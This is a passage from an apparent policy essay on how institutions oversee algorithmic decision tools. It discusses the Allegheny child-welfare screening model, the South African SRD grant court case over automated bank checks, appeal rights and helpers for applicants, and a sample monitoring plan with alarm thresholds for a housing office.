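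The staff's explanations suggest how they narrowed the gap. In a 2022 GroupLens blog post about the study, a co-author quotes a worker who thought a prison term from ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today", though the model may have counted it.

A smaller gap in investigation rates is not necessarily fairer, since some families may need more help than others. An evaluation that the county commissioned found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the gap in accuracy. *Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which showing staff a score reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Software can therefore help correct staff errors, just as staff can correct software errors, and an office has to measure both effects to know which is occurring.

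All these Allegheny figures describe a version that the county replaced in November 2018. The second version dropped public assistance as an input and added birth records. It was still in use when Cheng and colleagues published their study. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities. The most recent county document that Pandey and Saxena analysed is a 2024 evaluation, so it does not establish whether staff still use the tool in late 2026.

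That evaluation covers accuracy and racial disparities. Pandey and Saxena object that it leaves out the question of whether poverty should count as a sign of risk to a child. They are right that measuring accuracy cannot answer that question, and a county that monitors only accuracy and disparities will never have occasion to discuss it.

### Notice, reasons, correction and appeal

Staff can only correct the errors they notice, and the person whose file is wrong often knows before they do. Contestability means that this person can challenge a decision and get it changed. It has four parts, and each can fail separately.

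Notice tells people that a decision has been made and that software played a part in it. The man at the railway station has no address, so the housing office would have to reach him through an outreach worker. The reasons it gives must be ones he can check, such as "Nothing in your file from the last seven days shows where you sleep" rather than "Your score is 0.31." If he supplies the missing fact, correction means changing the record, ranking him again and looking for the same error in other files.

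An appeal goes to someone who did not make the original decision and who can accept new evidence and change the result. It also has to be quick, because an applicant can win and still be homeless if the office lets the flat to someone else before it hears the appeal.

### South Africa's automated grant checks in court

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows what happens when most of this is missing. The grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults under 60 with little or no income, and about 8 million people receive it. Regulations from April 2022 require people to apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks each application against government databases and the applicant's bank account. The bank check is fully automated, so the system goes beyond decision support, although it needs no machine learning.

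The bank check counts every deposit as income, whatever it is for. A woman whose brother sends her R700 to buy their mother's medicine would exceed the monthly limit of R624 and lose the grant. The databases are often out of date and can list people as employees or students long after they have left.

When the 2022 regulations took effect, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the fall to the new digital process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the process cannot explain the whole fall. The government raised the limit to R624 after another lawsuit.

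The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must realise progressively within its available resources. The National Treasury argued that a scheme of this size needs protection against fraud, and that no other method proves income as reliably as checking bank accounts.

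In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala (2025) found that the government's automated bank check violated the rights to equality and social assistance. He agreed that safeguards were necessary but held that they must be reasonable and fair. He held that income means regular money from work or investments, so a single deposit does not count. He also held that the government is responsible for keeping the databases accurate and that it was "absurd" to expect applicants to do it. He found that the government persisted with the check to reduce the number of recipients. It had accepted that about 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

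The government won on one point. The judge allowed the application form to keep asking how people support themselves and how much money they received last month, as long as SASSA counts only what is legally income.

The appeal process could not correct bad data, because applicants were not allowed to submit new evidence. Someone whom a database wrongly listed as employed could only ask SASSA to look at the same information again. The government's lawyers conceded in court that this was too narrow. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups bringing the case put the database error rate at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99%. These are one side's figures, but if the error rate was anywhere near 33%, a 99% rejection rate means that the appeals were not working.

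The ruling required the government to let unsuccessful applicants present new evidence and to deal with late and missing payments, according to a summary by the law firm Fasken (2025). It also ordered in-person applications, a higher income limit and gradual increases in the grant. The government appealed, and an appeal normally suspends such an order. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November. The Treasury says expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year.

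Gaffley concludes that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that governments must monitor whether they comply with the constitution. An institution should not leave that monitoring to the courts, because litigation can take years. The groups in this case sued in July 2023, and the rules are still in dispute more than three years later.

### Building intermediaries into the process

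The ruling on South Africa's SRD grant rejected the idea that rural applicants could borrow their chief's smartphone to apply. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* that judges at the appeal hearing asked whether the government's kiosks and other assistance were enough for people without phones or digital skills. An institution that expects people to find help informally is relying on help it doesn't provide or check.

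In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Naveena Karusala and colleagues studied this kind of help among people seeking land ownership services in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. Many faced serious barriers to following up on a decision, let alone challenging it, and relied on intermediaries such as lawyers and non-profit staff. The researchers call this open-ended support "accompaniment", a term borrowed from global health. They argue that public services should take on more of the burden by preventing wrongful denials and making challenges easier, because a right to an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot act on it.

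The housing office could let each applicant name a helper, who would receive copies of every notice, ask for reasons and submit evidence. It could also pay a few independent organisations to help applicants who have nobody to name. The applicant must be able to remove a helper privately, since a violent husband might have named himself as the helper.

Help of this kind will never reach everyone. If 40% of appeals made with a helper succeed but only 10% of those made without one do, the office is probably rejecting many valid claims from people who have no helper. It should then review a sample of those people's rejected claims, including those that nobody appealed.

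### A monitoring plan for each value

General measures of a model's quality would miss most of these failures. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose starting from what worries people in a particular workplace. Their example is a railway operator that uses software to rank job applicants. Someone asks whether employees are relying on the tool too much and losing skills, and the evaluators define "over-reliance" by signs they can observe. They also work out how the problem could arise, for instance because hurried recruiters read only the top of the list, and whether they can detect it from the software's output or only by studying people at work.

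The method deliberately stops short of final measures. A monitoring plan has to add a number that triggers action, a person who must act, and a date for reconsidering the specification with decision subjects' representatives. The housing office's plan might look like this:

| Value | Measure | Alarm level | Owner | Specification reopens with applicants' panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest need first | Time from a report of someone sleeping outdoors to a caseworker's visit | More than 10% wait over seven days in any month | Head of casework | Every March and September |
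| Equal treatment | Gap between citizens and foreigners in the share of recommended visits that caseworkers skip | 8 percentage points in a quarter | Equality officer | Every March |
| Confidentiality | Staff who open a sensitive record without permission | One | Data protection officer | Before any new data source |
| Careful spending | Flats empty for more than 30 days | 10% of vacancies in a quarter | Finance director | Every October, before the budget |
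| Fair hearing | Share of appeals that succeed | Under 5% or over 30% in a quarter | City ombudsman | Every March |

An alarm also reopens the relevant part of the specification within 30 days, unless the owner can show the panel that the cause is not in that part. The last line has two alarm levels because a very low rate of successful appeals may mean that appeals cannot correct anything, while a very high rate suggests careless first decisions.

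The number of overrides is hard to interpret by itself. If caseworkers never reject a suggestion, the software may be excellent or nobody may be checking it. Allegheny's database fault accidentally tested whether staff were checking. The housing office could test this deliberately by giving every caseworker five invented files each month with wrong suggestions, some too urgent and some not urgent enough. Staff should know about the tests, and the office should remove the files before they affect anyone's place in the queue.

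The equal treatment line compares how often caseworkers skip recommended visits to citizens and to foreigners. Suppose that in one quarter the software recommends 300 visits to citizens and 100 to foreigners, and caseworkers skip 30 of the visits to citizens (10%) and 20 of the visits to foreigners (20%). The ten-point gap exceeds the eight-point alarm level, so the alarm goes off. If nationality made no difference, chance would produce a gap of eight points or more in about one quarter in 28, or once in seven years. This check could easily miss a smaller gap. With a full year's 1,600 recommendations, the office could lower the alarm level to four points without raising the risk of a false alarm.

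The equality officer, who can open the separate nationality file, then reads the notes on all 50 skipped visits. If the reason in most of the notes about foreigners is "no interpreter available", the office should book more interpreters, since the ranking rule is not at fault. If it is "can probably stay with relatives", caseworkers are applying a definition of danger that the director never approved, and the panel should discuss it with them within the month.
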